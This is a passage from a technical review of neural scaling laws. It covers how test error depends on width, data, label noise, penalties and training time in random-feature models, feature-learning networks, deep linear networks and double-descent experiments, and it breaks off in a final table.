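A second exponent, b, is enough to describe an uneven target if the squared size of pattern i in the target, v_i², falls as i^−(1+b). A larger b means an easier target, with less of its content in patterns that the model learns late. The random target of Bahri and colleagues has b = a. In statistics, a capacity condition is an assumption about how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall, and a source condition is an assumption about how well the target concentrates on the strong patterns. Here a describes the capacity, and a and b together describe the source.

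Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, worked out the exponents for all combinations of a and b. They also proved, under certain conditions on the features, the error formula that Simon and colleagues had derived less rigorously. Their bound on the approximation error is a percentage of the test error itself, so the formula stays accurate as the error goes to zero, which a proof about exponents requires. The formula also closely matched random-feature experiments on 300 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. (Defilippis and colleagues use "variance-limited" for models with unlimited data and too few features, which Bahri and colleagues call resolution-limited.)

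With unlimited data, the error falls as w^(−b) when b is below 1 + a. For easier targets, which have a larger b, the exponent stays at 1 + a because random features capture even the strong patterns imperfectly. With unlimited features, no noise and no penalty, the exponent in D is also b, up to a maximum of 2(1 + a). The two exponents therefore agree for hard targets and can differ for easy ones. If a = 0.5 and b = 2, the error falls as w^(−1.5) with unlimited data and as D^(−2) with unlimited features.

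With an easy target, a model can also have many more features than examples and still be too narrow to get the full benefit of new data. When b is above 1 + a and w is above D, the plateau falls as D^(−b), but the gap between the error and the plateau falls only as D^(−a)/w. With a = 0.5 and b = 2, the gap exceeds the plateau until w reaches roughly D^1.5, or about a million features for 10,000 examples. Below that width, the error falls with D as roughly D^(−0.5) instead of D^(−2). Atanasov and colleagues found this regime in a range of random-feature models and traced it to the variance between different draws of the features.

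### Label noise and the ridge penalty

The effects of noise and the penalty are easiest to follow through k, the number of patterns the model learns. It is roughly the smallest of three numbers: w, D and the number of patterns strong enough to outweigh the ridge penalty. For a target with b below 1 + a, the results of Defilippis and colleagues amount to

error ≈ k^(−b) + s²k/D,

leaving out constants and the noise in the test answers. The first term is the unlearned tail. The second is the label noise that the model absorbs, which grows with every pattern it fits.

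Without a penalty, a model with more features than examples has k = D, and the second term never falls. At infinite width it tends to the noise variance times a, so with a = 0.5 the error levels off at half the noise variance however many examples the model gets, because the model fits all the noise in each new example. With too strong a penalty, k is small and the first term dominates. The penalty then limits performance, and extra features barely help.

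The best k balances the two terms. It grows as D^(1/(1+b)), and the error falls as D^(−b/(1+b)). With b = 0.5, noise lowers the best exponent in D from 1/2 to 1/3. The width needs to grow only as D^(2/3) to reach this rate, so a million examples need about 10,000 features. A model of about that width achieves the same exponent without a penalty, because its limited width reduces the noise that a penalty would otherwise suppress.

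Real image tasks may be close to noise-free. Simon and colleagues fitted infinitely wide convolutional kernels to MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The error fell as a power of D with no sign of a noise floor, and test error was lowest with almost no penalty. When they added artificial label noise, a positive penalty worked best. Their theory predicts that, at large D, the best penalty is zero if the ratio of the noise variance to the unpenalised model's error on noise-free data is at most (b − a)/[a(1 + a)]. This threshold is 2 for a = 0.5 and b = 2. For a random target with b = a, it is zero, so any noise makes a penalty worthwhile.

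### Stopping early

All these results assume that training has converged. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) follows the error during training for a random target with power-law eigenvalues. Gradient descent learns each pattern at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue λ_i, so it learns strong patterns first. In this setup the gradient is a sum over the examples, so the rate is also proportional to D. After a training time t, the model has learned roughly the patterns for which Dtλ_i is above 1. Their number grows as (Dt)^(1/(1+a)), and the unlearned tail shrinks as (Dt)^(−a/(1+a)). With a = 0.5, the error of a model stopped at a fixed time therefore falls as D^(−1/3), even without noise, while that of a fully trained model falls as D^(−1/2).

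Kramp and colleagues also added random noise to the training steps. The noise's contribution to the test error grows with training time t as t^(1/(1+a)), so the error falls and then rises. The best stopping time depends on a and the strength of the noise, but not on the number of examples or features. A ridge penalty limited the later rise but had little effect on the minimum error.

The simulations followed the predicted power laws, although corrections for the finite number of features were too large to ignore. But the student model has exactly the same features as the target, so this design cannot measure how much worse a model performs when it is too narrow.

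### Students trained by teachers

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a random-feature model, the teacher, trained on noisy labelled examples, and a second model, the student, trained only on the teacher's predictions for fresh inputs. The student cannot achieve a better exponent than an optimally tuned teacher, but it can improve on a badly tuned one.

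With no penalty and a = b = 0.5, a very wide teacher's error levels off at half the noise variance, because the teacher has fitted noise in about D patterns. A student with at least as many inputs and a suitable penalty can learn only the strongest D^(2/3) or so of these patterns, which avoids fitting most of the noise. Its error then falls as D^(−1/3), the best rate possible for this task. Wu and colleagues show that a student can always improve the exponent when fitted noise dominates the teacher's error, but only in some cases when unlearned patterns dominate it.

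They checked their error formula on MNIST, using teachers and students with the same width and number of examples. The measured student errors matched the predicted curves across a range of widths, penalties and sample sizes. The predictions used eigenvalues estimated from MNIST, so the match supports the formula but does not test whether the spectrum is a pure power law. The proof is weaker than the one for a single model because its bound on the approximation error does not shrink along with the student's error. It therefore guarantees the predicted exponents only in part of the range.

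### Reading a single exponent

Several of these mechanisms can produce the same exponent. An exponent near 1 in width may come from the variance-limited approach to a plateau, from resolution-limited scaling where the spectrum and target have a = b = 1, or, under the 4/d rule, from data with four independent directions. An exponent of 1/3 in training-set size could come from a noise-free task with b = 1/3, a noisy one with b = 1/2 and the best penalty, or a model with a = 1/2 whose training was stopped early.

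The variance-limited exponent is 1/2 when test error is plotted against a deep network's parameter count. A resolution-limited model with a = b = 1/2 would give the same exponent.

Repeating the measurement with more data can distinguish the two explanations for an exponent in width. If the model is resolution-limited, with w far below D, doubling D hardly changes the error at a given width. If it is variance-limited, with w far above D, doubling D lowers the plateau and changes the gap between the error and the plateau, which is proportional to D^(1−a)/w for a random target. With a = 0.5, the plateau falls by about 30% and the gap at a given width grows by about 40%. Blurring or pooling the images is another test, because it should change a resolution-limited exponent but leave a variance-limited one at 1.

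## Solvable models of networks that learn their features

Widening a random-feature model adds more random features, chosen without regard to the task. Suppose the target is the square of one weighted sum of 400 inputs, minus the average of that square. A single neuron that squares its weighted sum can represent this target exactly once training has found the right weights. But 400 such neurons with random weights capture less than 1% of the target's variance, even with unlimited data, because quadratic functions of 400 inputs have 80,200 independent components and the fixed neurons provide only 400 combinations of them. An infinitely wide model can represent all the components, but it needs on the order of 80,000 examples to learn the target. Training the hidden weights reduces the task to finding 400 numbers, the weights in the target's sum.

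In 2026, two groups calculated how test error depends on width in networks that learn their features in this way.

### Width as a limit on rank

Girardin and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of w neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the d inputs. The output is the sum of these squares minus a constant that makes its average zero. Training adjusts the N = wd hidden weights and leaves the output weights fixed, the reverse of a random-feature model.

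The output depends on the hidden weights only through a d × d matrix S. Its entry in row p and column q is the product of a neuron's weights on inputs p and q, summed over all neurons. Each neuron contributes one direction in the space of inputs, so the rank of S, its number of independent directions, is at most the width w. For example, a single neuron can compute x₁², but x₁² + x₂²/4 needs two. The best a network of width 1 can do with the second target is to learn x₁² and miss x₂²/4.

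The target has the same form, with its own matrix. That matrix's i-th largest eigenvalue, the strength of its i-th direction, is proportional to i^(−g), where g is greater than 1/2. (This g is unrelated to the ratio N/D in linear regression.) The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and the training answers contain noise of variance s². Girardin and colleagues measure half the squared error, leave out the noise in the test answers, and scale the target so that a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

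With plenty of data, a network of width w learns the w strongest directions. Its error is the sum of the squares of the remaining eigenvalues, and this sum falls as

w^(1−2g).

For g = 1.25, the exponent is −1.5, and the error is about 0.25 at width 1, 0.052 at width 4 and 0.007 at width 16. Increasing the width from 4 to 16 reduces the error about sevenfold, close to the eightfold reduction a pure power law would give.

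The calculation is similar to the one for the unlearned tail in random-feature models, but it uses the target's own directions, which the network has to learn, instead of the directions of a fixed kernel.

### When extra neurons fit noise

The small-width law holds only while the data can reveal another direction. Estimating one direction means estimating d weights, so the noise that the network absorbs is roughly s²d/D per neuron. With a weak penalty on the weights, the error up to the interpolation peak is therefore, leaving out constants,

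error ≈ w^(1−2g) + s²wd/D.

The two terms have the same order of magnitude at w = (D/d)^(1/(2g)). Beyond that width, the remaining target directions are too weak to distinguish from the noise. Additional neurons fit directions unrelated to the target, and the error grows in proportion to w.

The table shows the full sequence for g = 1.25, a weak penalty and a number of examples between d and d². The worked example has 400 inputs and 40,000 training examples. The boundaries leave out constants except at the peak, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

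| Width | In the example | Error as width grows |
|---|---|---|
| below (D/d)^0.4 | below 6 | falls as w^(−1.5) |
| from there to the peak | 6 to 50 | rises in proportion to w |
| D/(2d) | 50 | peaks |
| from the peak to D^0.6/d^0.2 | 50 to 170 | falls as 1/w |
| above D^0.6/d^0.2 | above 170 | stays constant |

The peak is the interpolation peak, and a weaker penalty makes it higher. In the theory, dividing the penalty by eight multiplies the peak error by four. The equations put the peak at D = 2wd, where the network has half as many trained weights as examples, whereas a random-feature model peaks at N = D. The factor of 2 is somewhat uncertain, because a network cannot in general match D noisy answers exactly with fewer than D weights. It is more certain that the network width at the peak grows in proportion to D/d.

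Past the peak, the error falls as 1/w, the same exponent as in a random-feature model. The fitted noise directions become weaker as the network gets wider, so they add less error. The error stops falling at a finite width. Penalizing the squared weights also penalizes the sum of the eigenvalues of S, and this penalty and the data together determine how many directions the best solution uses. Once w exceeds this number, the limit on rank no longer matters, and a wider network computes the same function.

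The plateau itself can rise with more data. For g = 1.25, 400 inputs and a weak penalty, it falls until there are roughly 4,400 examples, rises until there are about 160,000, and then falls again. While it rises, a very wide network uses the extra examples partly to fit more noise.

Without label noise, the error falls as w^(1−2g) until w is about D/d and then stays level. Girardin and colleagues conclude that large width and a weak penalty are always preferable in this case. With noisy labels, a strong penalty removes the rise and the peak, but a penalty stronger than necessary leaves the plateau too high.

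### The best width

With noisy data and a weak penalty, the best width grows as (D/d)^(1/(2g)), up to a maximum of d. For g = 1.25, ten times as much data raises the best width by a factor of about 2.5, and the error at that width falls as D^(−0.6) until the width reaches d. No method can achieve a better exponent on this task, even with unlimited computing power and knowledge of how the data arose.

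A small width therefore regularises the network. A narrow network can fit the strong directions, which the data determine well, but has no capacity left to fit the noise. Random-feature models have a similar trade-off between leaving patterns unlearned and fitting noise, but each pattern requires one weight instead of d.

Girardin and colleagues find two other ways to reach the same exponent. The first is to tune the penalty, which works at any width above the number of directions the tuned solution uses, though the penalty on the individual weights has to shrink as 1/√w to have the same effect at each width. The second is to train a network with at least d neurons and then keep only the strongest directions of S. Training at full width has no bad local minima, so this method needs only one training run, while finding the best width or penalty usually takes several.

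With relatively little data, the minimum before the peak and the plateau after it have errors of the same order, and which is lower depends on constants. The best width can therefore change abruptly. In simulations with g = 0.6, reducing the label noise made the best width jump from the minimum before the peak to the start of the plateau.

### Simulations and proofs

Girardin and colleagues tested the theory by training the quadratic network with 400 inputs, using L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. For g = 1.25, the measured errors followed the predicted curves closely, even at width 1. As width increased, the errors first fell with the predicted exponent of −1.5, then reached a minimum at a finite width. At the best width for each training-set size, the error followed the predicted D^(−0.6). Repeated runs differed too little to see on the plots.

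The small-width law has the strongest mathematical support. The link between width and rank is exact, and a 1936 theorem by Eckart and Young shows that no matrix of rank w can approximate the target better than the target's w strongest directions. The tail sum is therefore a rigorous lower bound on the error of any network of width w. The argument that training reaches this bound is heuristic.

The rest of the theory for w below d is heuristic too. Girardin and colleagues derive the equations for a number of examples that grows as d² and a width that grows as d, then assume that they also hold for other growth rates. The derivation also assumes replica symmetry, an assumption from statistical physics that existing proofs justify only when the training problem is convex, meaning that it has no separate local minima. A limit on rank makes the problem non-convex. One check on this assumption,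 a stability condition, holds at small widths but fails where the network fits noise directions, unless D is much larger than d². Girardin and colleagues caution that the condition may not mean much outside the original setting. The simulations are therefore better evidence than the derivation for the rise, the peak and the 1/w descent.

### A teacher with a hierarchy of neurons

The second model, from *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026), has a different kind of neuron. A teacher network with one hidden layer of h neurons generates the training answers. "Extensive width" means that h is proportional to the number of inputs d. The i-th neuron's output weight is proportional to i^(−g), so the first neurons matter most. In the main experiments, the teacher has 200 inputs, 100 neurons with an S-shaped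 response (tanh), and g = 1.

They compare two kinds of student. The Bayes-optimal student, a theoretical benchmark, is given the form of the teacher, the output weights and the amount of noise, but not the hidden weights. For each new input, it averages the predictions from all possible hidden weights, weighting each by its probability given the training data. No other method has a lower average squared error. This student has unlimited computing power and no width to choose, so its error is the lowest the data allow, which a trained network may not reach. The other student is an ordinary network of width w, no wider than the teacher, trained with Adam, a common version of gradient descent.

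For the Bayes-optimal student, each of the teacher's neurons is a feature that is either learnable or not. Feature i is learnable if

(D/d) × (its output weight)² / (s² + error)

exceeds a threshold that depends only on the neurons' response. The error is in the denominator because the features that the student has not yet learned act as extra noise. As D grows, the features cross the threshold one at a time, strongest first. Each jumps from no overlap with the teacher to a substantial one, so the error comes down in small steps.

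Let k be the number of learnable features. Each one contributes an error of order d/D, because the student still has to estimate d weights, while each unlearnable feature contributes the square of its output weight. When g is above 1/2, the total is of order kd/D, which gives two regimes:

- While some features are still out of reach, k grows as (D/d)^(1/(2g)), and the error falls as D^(1/(2g)−1).
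- Once all h features are learnable, k stays at h, and the error falls as 1/D.

With g = 1, quadrupling the data in the first regime doubles the number of learnable features and halves the error. The second regime begins when D is of order h^(2g)d, or about two million examples for the teacher in the experiments.

### What the trained students did

When a trained student is narrower than k, its width limits it to learning roughly w features. The error comes from the output weights of the features it doesn't learn, and it falls as w^(1−2g). The quadratic network follows the same law, and for g = 1 the exponent is −1. In the experiments, the error fell with width at about this rate up to a critical width and then rose. With 40,000 examples, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than one with 100 neurons, as many as the teacher.

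Nguyen and Barbier attribute the rise to statistical compressibility. If only k features are learnable, the contributions of the teacher's other neurons look like random noise, and the data effectively come from a k-neuron teacher with noisier answers. A wider student's spare neurons fit that noise. At 40,000 examples, even the widest student had only about 20,000 trained weights, so this comparison cannot show whether the error would fall again beyond an interpolation peak.

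The exponent in training-set size D depends on how the experimenter chooses the width. When the student's width was near the theoretical k, or was the best in a grid search, the error exponents were fairly close to the two Bayes-optimal ones. In the first regime, full-width students had higher errors but a steeper slope, because they overfit more and this overfitting shrank as data accumulated. A steep slope in D can therefore mean that the network is too wide for its data.

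At the largest training sets, the trained students fell short of the 1/D law because they did not learn the weakest features, about 5% of the total. Nguyen and Barbier cannot tell whether this is due to a fundamental limit on efficient algorithms or to their own training settings.

Like the quadratic theory, the Bayes-optimal theory is heuristic. It treats the combined effect of all other features on any one feature as Gaussian noise, and Nguyen and Barbier prove one of the supporting assumptions only for teachers with equal output weights. They also sampled from the Bayesian student directly, and the errors matched the theory. But these simulations started with the k learnable features already set to the teacher's values, so they do not test the predicted k. The claim that the trained student shares the Bayes-optimal exponents is a conjecture based on the experiments. The evidence is weaker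 for the width exponent, because a 100-neuron teacher leaves only a short range of widths to fit. A second set of experiments tests another hierarchy, with g = 1.2 and a predicted exponent of −1.4.

### A peak that training removes

Deep linear networks allow random and trained features to be compared in the same architecture. Each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so the whole network computes a linear function, however many layers it has. Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022), in *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*, compared networks with random, fixed hidden layers to networks in which every layer learns. In both cases, they drew the trained weights at random from all settings that fit the training data exactly, favouring those more probable under a Gaussian prior.

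The table gives the predicted squared errors for a network with one hidden layer, half as many examples as inputs, no label noise, and a prior that matches the size of the target's weights. A model that always answers zero would have an error of 1. The errors are high partly because they are for a single random draw of the weights, not for an average over many draws.

| Hidden width | Random features | All layers trained |
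|---|---|---|
| d/4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| d/2 | infinite | 1 |
| d | 1.25 | 1 |
| no limit | 1 | 1 |

The random-feature network's error has the familiar peak at w = D. It occurs here because a random layer narrower than the input is a bottleneck that discards part of the information the target depends on, and the missing part acts like noise. A trained layer can learn to pass on the information the target depends on, and for a linear target even one neuron is enough. If the prior does not match the target, the trained network's error does vary with width, but it still has no peak at w = D. Label noise produces a peak in both kinds of network as the number of examples approaches the number of inputs, although a bottleneck hides it in the random-feature network.

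At large widths, the two kinds of network are much harder to tell apart. With a matched prior and label noise of variance s², each hidden layer adds about s²D/w to the error of an infinitely wide network, whether or not the layer learns. When there are fewer examples than inputs, the two kinds of network differ only in the next term, of order (D/w)². An exponent of 1 is therefore not evidence that a network's features are fixed, and in this model the coefficient does not distinguish the two kinds either.

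Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also find that the fully trained network does best when it is either as wide or as narrow as possible, depending on the prior and the noise. In the two 2026 models, the best width is in between. One likely reason for the difference is that a linear target has only one direction to learn, so there are no weaker directions to weigh against the noise. The results come from the replica method and agree well with numerical calculations for 100 inputs.

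### Where the predictions part from random-feature theory

With unlimited data, a random-feature model's width exponent can be at most 1 + a, a limit set by the kernel's eigenvalues. In the two 2026 models, the exponent is 2g − 1, which has no upper limit and depends only on the target. Changing the distribution used to initialize the network should therefore leave the small-width exponent unchanged, if training succeeds.

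The other main difference is how the models approach the plateau. A random-feature model keeps a gap of order 1/w at any finite width, whereas the quadratic network reaches its plateau at a finite width and has no gap beyond it. But the quadratic theory leaves out initialisation variance, because it describes the best possible fit to the training data, which does not depend on the starting weights. Differences between random starts could still produce a 1/w gap in an actual network, so the theory does not predict what an experimenter would measure at very large widths.

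Depth could change the exponents considerably. Nguyen and Barbier extended their Bayes-optimal calculation to a teacher with two hidden layers, whose widths both grow in proportion to d. In this case, the student learns nothing until D is on the order of the number of weights in the first layer. Well beyond that point, the error falls as 1/D regardless of the hierarchy of output weights, so the slower first regime disappears. They did not derive a corresponding law for how error depends on the width of a trained student.

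Both models also assume inputs that vary equally in every direction, which natural images do not. Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, train two-layer networks on inputs whose covariance eigenvalues follow a power law. They find that error late in training then falls as a power law of training time instead of exponentially. Their scaling law for model size applies to linear neurons and comes from reducing the number of inputs rather than the hidden width, so it does not show how error scales with the width of a nonlinear network.

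Both models also restrict the type of neuron. One uses only neurons that square their input, and the theory of the other requires a response with no quadratic component, such as tanh. Neither covers rectified linear neurons, the most common kind in experiments. Nguyen and Barbier expect the same scaling laws for these neurons but without the abrupt jumps, because a single rectified linear feature becomes learnable gradually. Girardin and colleagues do not claim that their exponents carry over to realistic deep networks. They conjecture that the same phase diagram holds for a single attention head, the component a language model uses to relate tokens to one another, because the head's internal width also limits the rank of a learned matrix.

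## Experiments near the interpolation threshold

Trained networks have the same kind of peak in test error as random-feature models, though not always at N = D. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces this behavior, called double descent, to work by Opper about three decades before Belkin and colleagues named it, and reproduces it in a linear model and in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. Experiments from 2018 and 2019 established double descent in deep networks.

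### Networks that jam

Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, trained networks with five hidden layers on the odd-even task, using up to 50,000 MNIST images. They used the squared hinge loss, in which an example adds nothing if its output has the right sign and a size of at least 1, called the margin. Otherwise, it adds half the square of the shortfall.

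As the parameter count N grew, the misclassification rate fell, rose to a sharp peak and then declined slowly. The peak came at the interpolation threshold N*, the smallest N at which training brought the loss to zero. Spigler and colleagues repeated the experiment with three training-set sizes, and the peaks lined up when plotted against N/N*.

The word "jamming" comes from the physics of grains. Loosely packed grains can move until none overlap, but above a critical density some overlaps always remain and the packing becomes rigid. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) worked out the analogy in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*. Fitting an example corresponds to separating two grains, and D/N corresponds to the density. The transition is sharp with the hinge loss because an example adds nothing to the loss once it meets the margin, just as grains exert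 no force until they touch. With cross-entropy, every example contributes to the loss however well the network fits it, which blurs the transition.

The analogy also gives an upper limit on N*. If training gets stuck before the loss reaches zero, something must block every direction in which the loss could fall. In networks of rectified linear neurons, the curvature of the output creates about N/2 such directions. Kinks in the neurons' response block about N/4 of them, and examples that miss the margin must block the rest, at most one each. Training can therefore get stuck only if at least N/4 examples miss the margin. There are only D examples, so N* is at most about 4D. Both fractions come from measurements on trained networks, so this is not a proof.

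### Where the threshold lies

Spigler and colleagues found that N* grew in proportion to D when the inputs and labels were random. With MNIST digits, N* was much smaller and grew more slowly than D, because regularities in the digits make them easier to fit. Depth, the number of inputs and the choice between hinge loss and cross-entropy made little difference.

In random-feature regression, by contrast, the threshold is at w = D for both random data and MNIST digits. With squared error, each output has to equal its target, so D examples impose D equations. The hinge loss imposes only D inequalities, and a network can satisfy many of them at once if the classes are easy to separate. A classifier can therefore reach its threshold well below N = D.

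Belkin and colleagues used squared error, and their thresholds follow the counting rule. With random features and 10,000 MNIST images, test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Having ten classes did not change this threshold, because each class had its own output weights.

Belkin and colleagues changed how they initialized the networks with a trained hidden layer at the threshold, where the peak appeared, which is a weakness of their procedure. Below the threshold, they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, because small networks tended to get stuck at poor fits. Above it, they started from random weights. As a check, they also trained networks of every size from random weights, and the results were noisier but still had a peak.

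### Larger networks and noisy labels

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the peak in more modern networks. Their ResNet-18s had w channels in the first group of layers and 2w, 4w and 8w in the later groups. The standard ResNet-18 has w = 64, and they varied w from very small values up to 64. They trained the networks with the Adam optimiser for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. To add label noise, they gave a fixed share of the training images a random wrong label before training.

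| Network | Data | Label noise | Test error near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | none | levels off, then falls again |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | up to 20% | peaks, more strongly with more noise |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | none | peaks |
| Five-layer convolutional network | CIFAR-100 | none | peaks |
| Transformer | German–English translation | none | peaks |

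The image results are misclassification rates. The results for the transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, are perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy per token.

Nakkiran and colleagues define a network's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error, and they propose that the peak comes where this number equals D. Anything that makes the training set harder to fit should then move the peak to wider networks, and the peak did move this way when they added label noise, used more examples or randomly altered the images during training. In the translation task, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences lowered the curve overall but also shifted it to the right, so at some widths the network trained on more data did worse.

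Longer training also increases effective complexity. The test error of a wide ResNet-18 trained on noisy labels fell, rose as the network began to fit all its training data, and then fell again. A medium-width network, which could only just fit the data by the end of training, had its lowest test error partway through.

The proposal predicts the location of the peak but not its height or how fast the error falls beyond it. It is also somewhat loose, because Nakkiran and colleagues chose 10% as the cutoff for "almost no error" by rule of thumb and do not specify how far from the threshold a network must be before extra width reliably helps.

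### Why the output grows

Geiger and colleagues (2019) derive a power law for the norm of the output in networks just above the threshold. This norm is the square root of the average squared output over the images. They assume the hinge loss and no penalty on the weights.

1. Training stops when every output has the right sign and a size of at least 1.
2. Multiplying all the outputs by the same number changes no prediction but makes the margin easier to meet. Meeting a margin of 1 with an output of norm R is therefore as hard as meeting a margin of 1/R with an output of norm 1.
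3. If the norm had to stay at 1, a larger margin would require more parameters. For small margins, the number required would be about N* + B × margin, where B is a constant.
4. A network with slightly more than N* parameters can therefore meet a margin of at most (N − N*)/B at norm 1.
5. The network starts with a norm of about 1, so it cannot yet meet the full margin. Its output has to grow until 1/R equals (N − N*)/B.

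At the end of training, the norm is therefore

R = B/(N − N*).

Halving the distance from the threshold doubles the norm. In step 3, Geiger and colleagues assume that the required number of parameters varies smoothly with the margin for deep networks, as it is known to do for the perceptron, a network with no hidden layers.

The squared norm diverges with exponent 2 in this argument, whereas the squared error in ridgeless regression diverges with exponent 1.

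The link between the norm and test error is weaker. Multiplying the output by a constant leaves its sign unchanged, so a large norm does not in itself cause misclassifications. Geiger and colleagues argue that the differences between networks trained from different random initializations also become very large near N*, which makes the boundary between the classes unstable. They measured a peak in the variance of the output there, but they do not derive an exponent for the misclassification rate.

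### The test on handwritten digits

Geiger and colleagues checked the prediction on the odd-even task with 10,000 training images and five hidden layers. They plotted the squared norm against the relative distance from the threshold, N/N* − 1, on logarithmic axes. The slope was about −2, as predicted.

The measured norm stopped rising close to the threshold. An infinite norm would take infinitely long to reach, so a limited training time cuts off the divergence. When Geiger and colleagues trained for longer, the power law extended closer to N*. The apparent threshold also shifted with training time, because a network that has almost fitted its data may only need more steps to finish.

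They therefore could not read N* off the training loss. Instead, they tuned it until the curves on the logarithmic plot were straight, which makes the test less strict. If the squared norm follows the predicted law exactly and a researcher fits it between 1% and 10% above the threshold, setting N* 0.5% too high gives a slope of −1.6 instead of −2, and setting it 0.5% too low gives −2.4. The curves would also bend slightly, but scatter between random starts could hide that. The data are consistent with an exponent of 1 for the norm but do not determine it precisely, and the test covers only one task and one depth.

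Cross-entropy should behave differently, because a network that already fits its data can always lower the loss by increasing its output. Geiger and colleagues expect the norm to grow without bound everywhere above N*, but only logarithmically with training time. After a realistic training time, a blurred peak should still appear near the threshold.

### Early stopping, weight decay and clean labels

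The growth of the output suggests why early stopping removes the peak in test error. A network near the threshold fits most of its examples fairly early, then spends the rest of training enlarging and distorting its output to fit the last few. Stopping before this later phase avoids most of the distortion. Spigler and colleagues recorded the lowest test error each network reached during training and found no peak in these values across networks. The final error was much higher than the lowest only near N*.

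Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, limits the norm directly. If the norm cannot grow, a network just above N* cannot meet the margin, so the threshold moves to a larger size and the norm no longer diverges. Belkin and colleagues note that such a penalty can also prevent a network of any size from fitting its training data exactly. They suggest that researchers long overlooked the peak partly because they routinely used penalties and early stopping, and partly because the peak is narrow enough that a coarse sweep of sizes can miss it.

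Clean labels help for a different reason. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that, as in the polynomial example, a network at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit its data, and wrong labels distort that fit everywhere. Correct labels cause less distortion, but a network too simple for the task still has to distort its output to fit them. This may be why the peak remained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. The odd-even task also had a peak without added noise, as random-feature theory would predict.

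### Tests from 2026

In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) isolated the effect of fitting noise by training five-layer convolutional networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 with every label replaced by a random one. Because these labels are unpredictable, the best possible answer gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, for a cross-entropy of 2.303. At a width of 14, near the threshold, ordinary networks had an average test cross-entropy of 8.659, equivalent to giving the right class a probability of about 1 in 5,800 every time. The misclassification rate does not capture this, because it counts confident and hesitant wrong guesses equally.

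They compared these networks with an approximation to Bayesian prediction, which averages over many plausible settings of the weights. They trained eight networks with a penalty on large weights and random noise in every step, then averaged the predictions of ten snapshots from each. The cross-entropy of this average was 2.303 at the same width, with no pronounced peak at any width. With 20% random labels, the peak in cross-entropy also disappeared. This is strong evidence that the peak comes from relying on one overconfident fit. But the comparison changes the penalty, the training noise and the averaging together, so it cannot show how much each contributes. Averaging ordinary networks worked less well on fully random labels, where the cross-entropy rose between widths 10 and 14 even with 16 networks.

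Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, found a peak in a very different kind of network. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, which they learn to do by predicting the noise added to real images. Urfin and colleagues trained models with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on small greyscale photographs of faces, and measured the squared error of the predicted noise. They made m noisy copies of each of the D training images. Each copy imposes 1,024 conditions, one per pixel, so counting conditions puts the threshold at 1,024 × m × D parameters. With 2,048 images and eight copies of each, the threshold is about 17 million parameters, and the peak was near it. They do not expect the rule to hold in general, partly because convolutional networks use the same weights at many positions.

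Beyond the peak, the test error fell to a plateau that was higher than its earlier minimum. A very large model that fits all the noisy copies comes close to memorising the training images, so it predicts the noise on new images badly. When Urfin and colleagues stopped training each model at its best point, the test error fell steadily as model size increased.

Ordinary diffusion training draws fresh noise at every pass, so m is in effect the number of passes, often about 2,000. The peak then lies far beyond the usual model sizes. With long training, the error rises towards the peak as width increases, and the model may never become wide enough for the error to fall again.

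### Narrow networks as slow learners

*Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence* (Boopathy and Fiete, 2024) offers a rival explanation, in which narrow networks behave like wider ones trained for less time. In its simplified model, each parameter changes the output at a fixed rate, so doubling the number of parameters doubles the speed of learning. What the network has learned then depends only on its size multiplied by its training time.

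They combine this with an idea about training time from *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) and other papers, that test error rises and then falls if a network learns noisy patterns quickly and useful ones slowly. After equal training, the narrowest networks have learned little, somewhat wider ones have learned mostly noise, and the widest have also learned the useful patterns. The peak would then not depend on a network being just able to fit the data. If networks learn a task's useful patterns faster than its noisy ones, there should be no peak, which could explain why the peak is so often missing.

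Boopathy and Fiete tested the trade-off with convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Wider networks began to generalise after fewer epochs, and the relationship was close to the predicted one. But they measured network size by the cube root of the parameter count, which they justify only by a heuristic argument. The trade-off also did not hold with Adam, the optimiser that Nakkiran and colleagues used for their ResNets.

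They offer three further results to support their account over the usual one: larger networks needed less data to generalise, label noise raised the error of even the widest networks, and error on CIFAR-10 and SVHN eventually rose with width. The last two are weak evidence, because random-feature theory also predicts that label noise raises the plateau and that, with enough noise, the best width can be below the threshold. The first comes from networks with a fixed training budget, whereas the usual theory describes networks that have finished training.

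Longer training distinguishes the two accounts better. Geiger and colleagues found that the threshold settles at a definite network size as training continues, whereas it would keep moving to smaller networks if only the product of size and time mattered. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise describe networks that are too small to ever fit their data and whose test error falls throughout training. Boopathy and Fiete's theorem guarantees the equivalence only early in training, because its error bound grows exponentially with training progress. Slow learning may therefore explain some peaks in briefly trained networks, but not the peak that remains after very long training.

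### Two inverse power laws

The divergence of the norm is easy to confuse with the approach to the plateau because both are inverse power laws with an exponent of 1 in some variable.

| | Just above the threshold | Far beyond the threshold |
|---|---|---|
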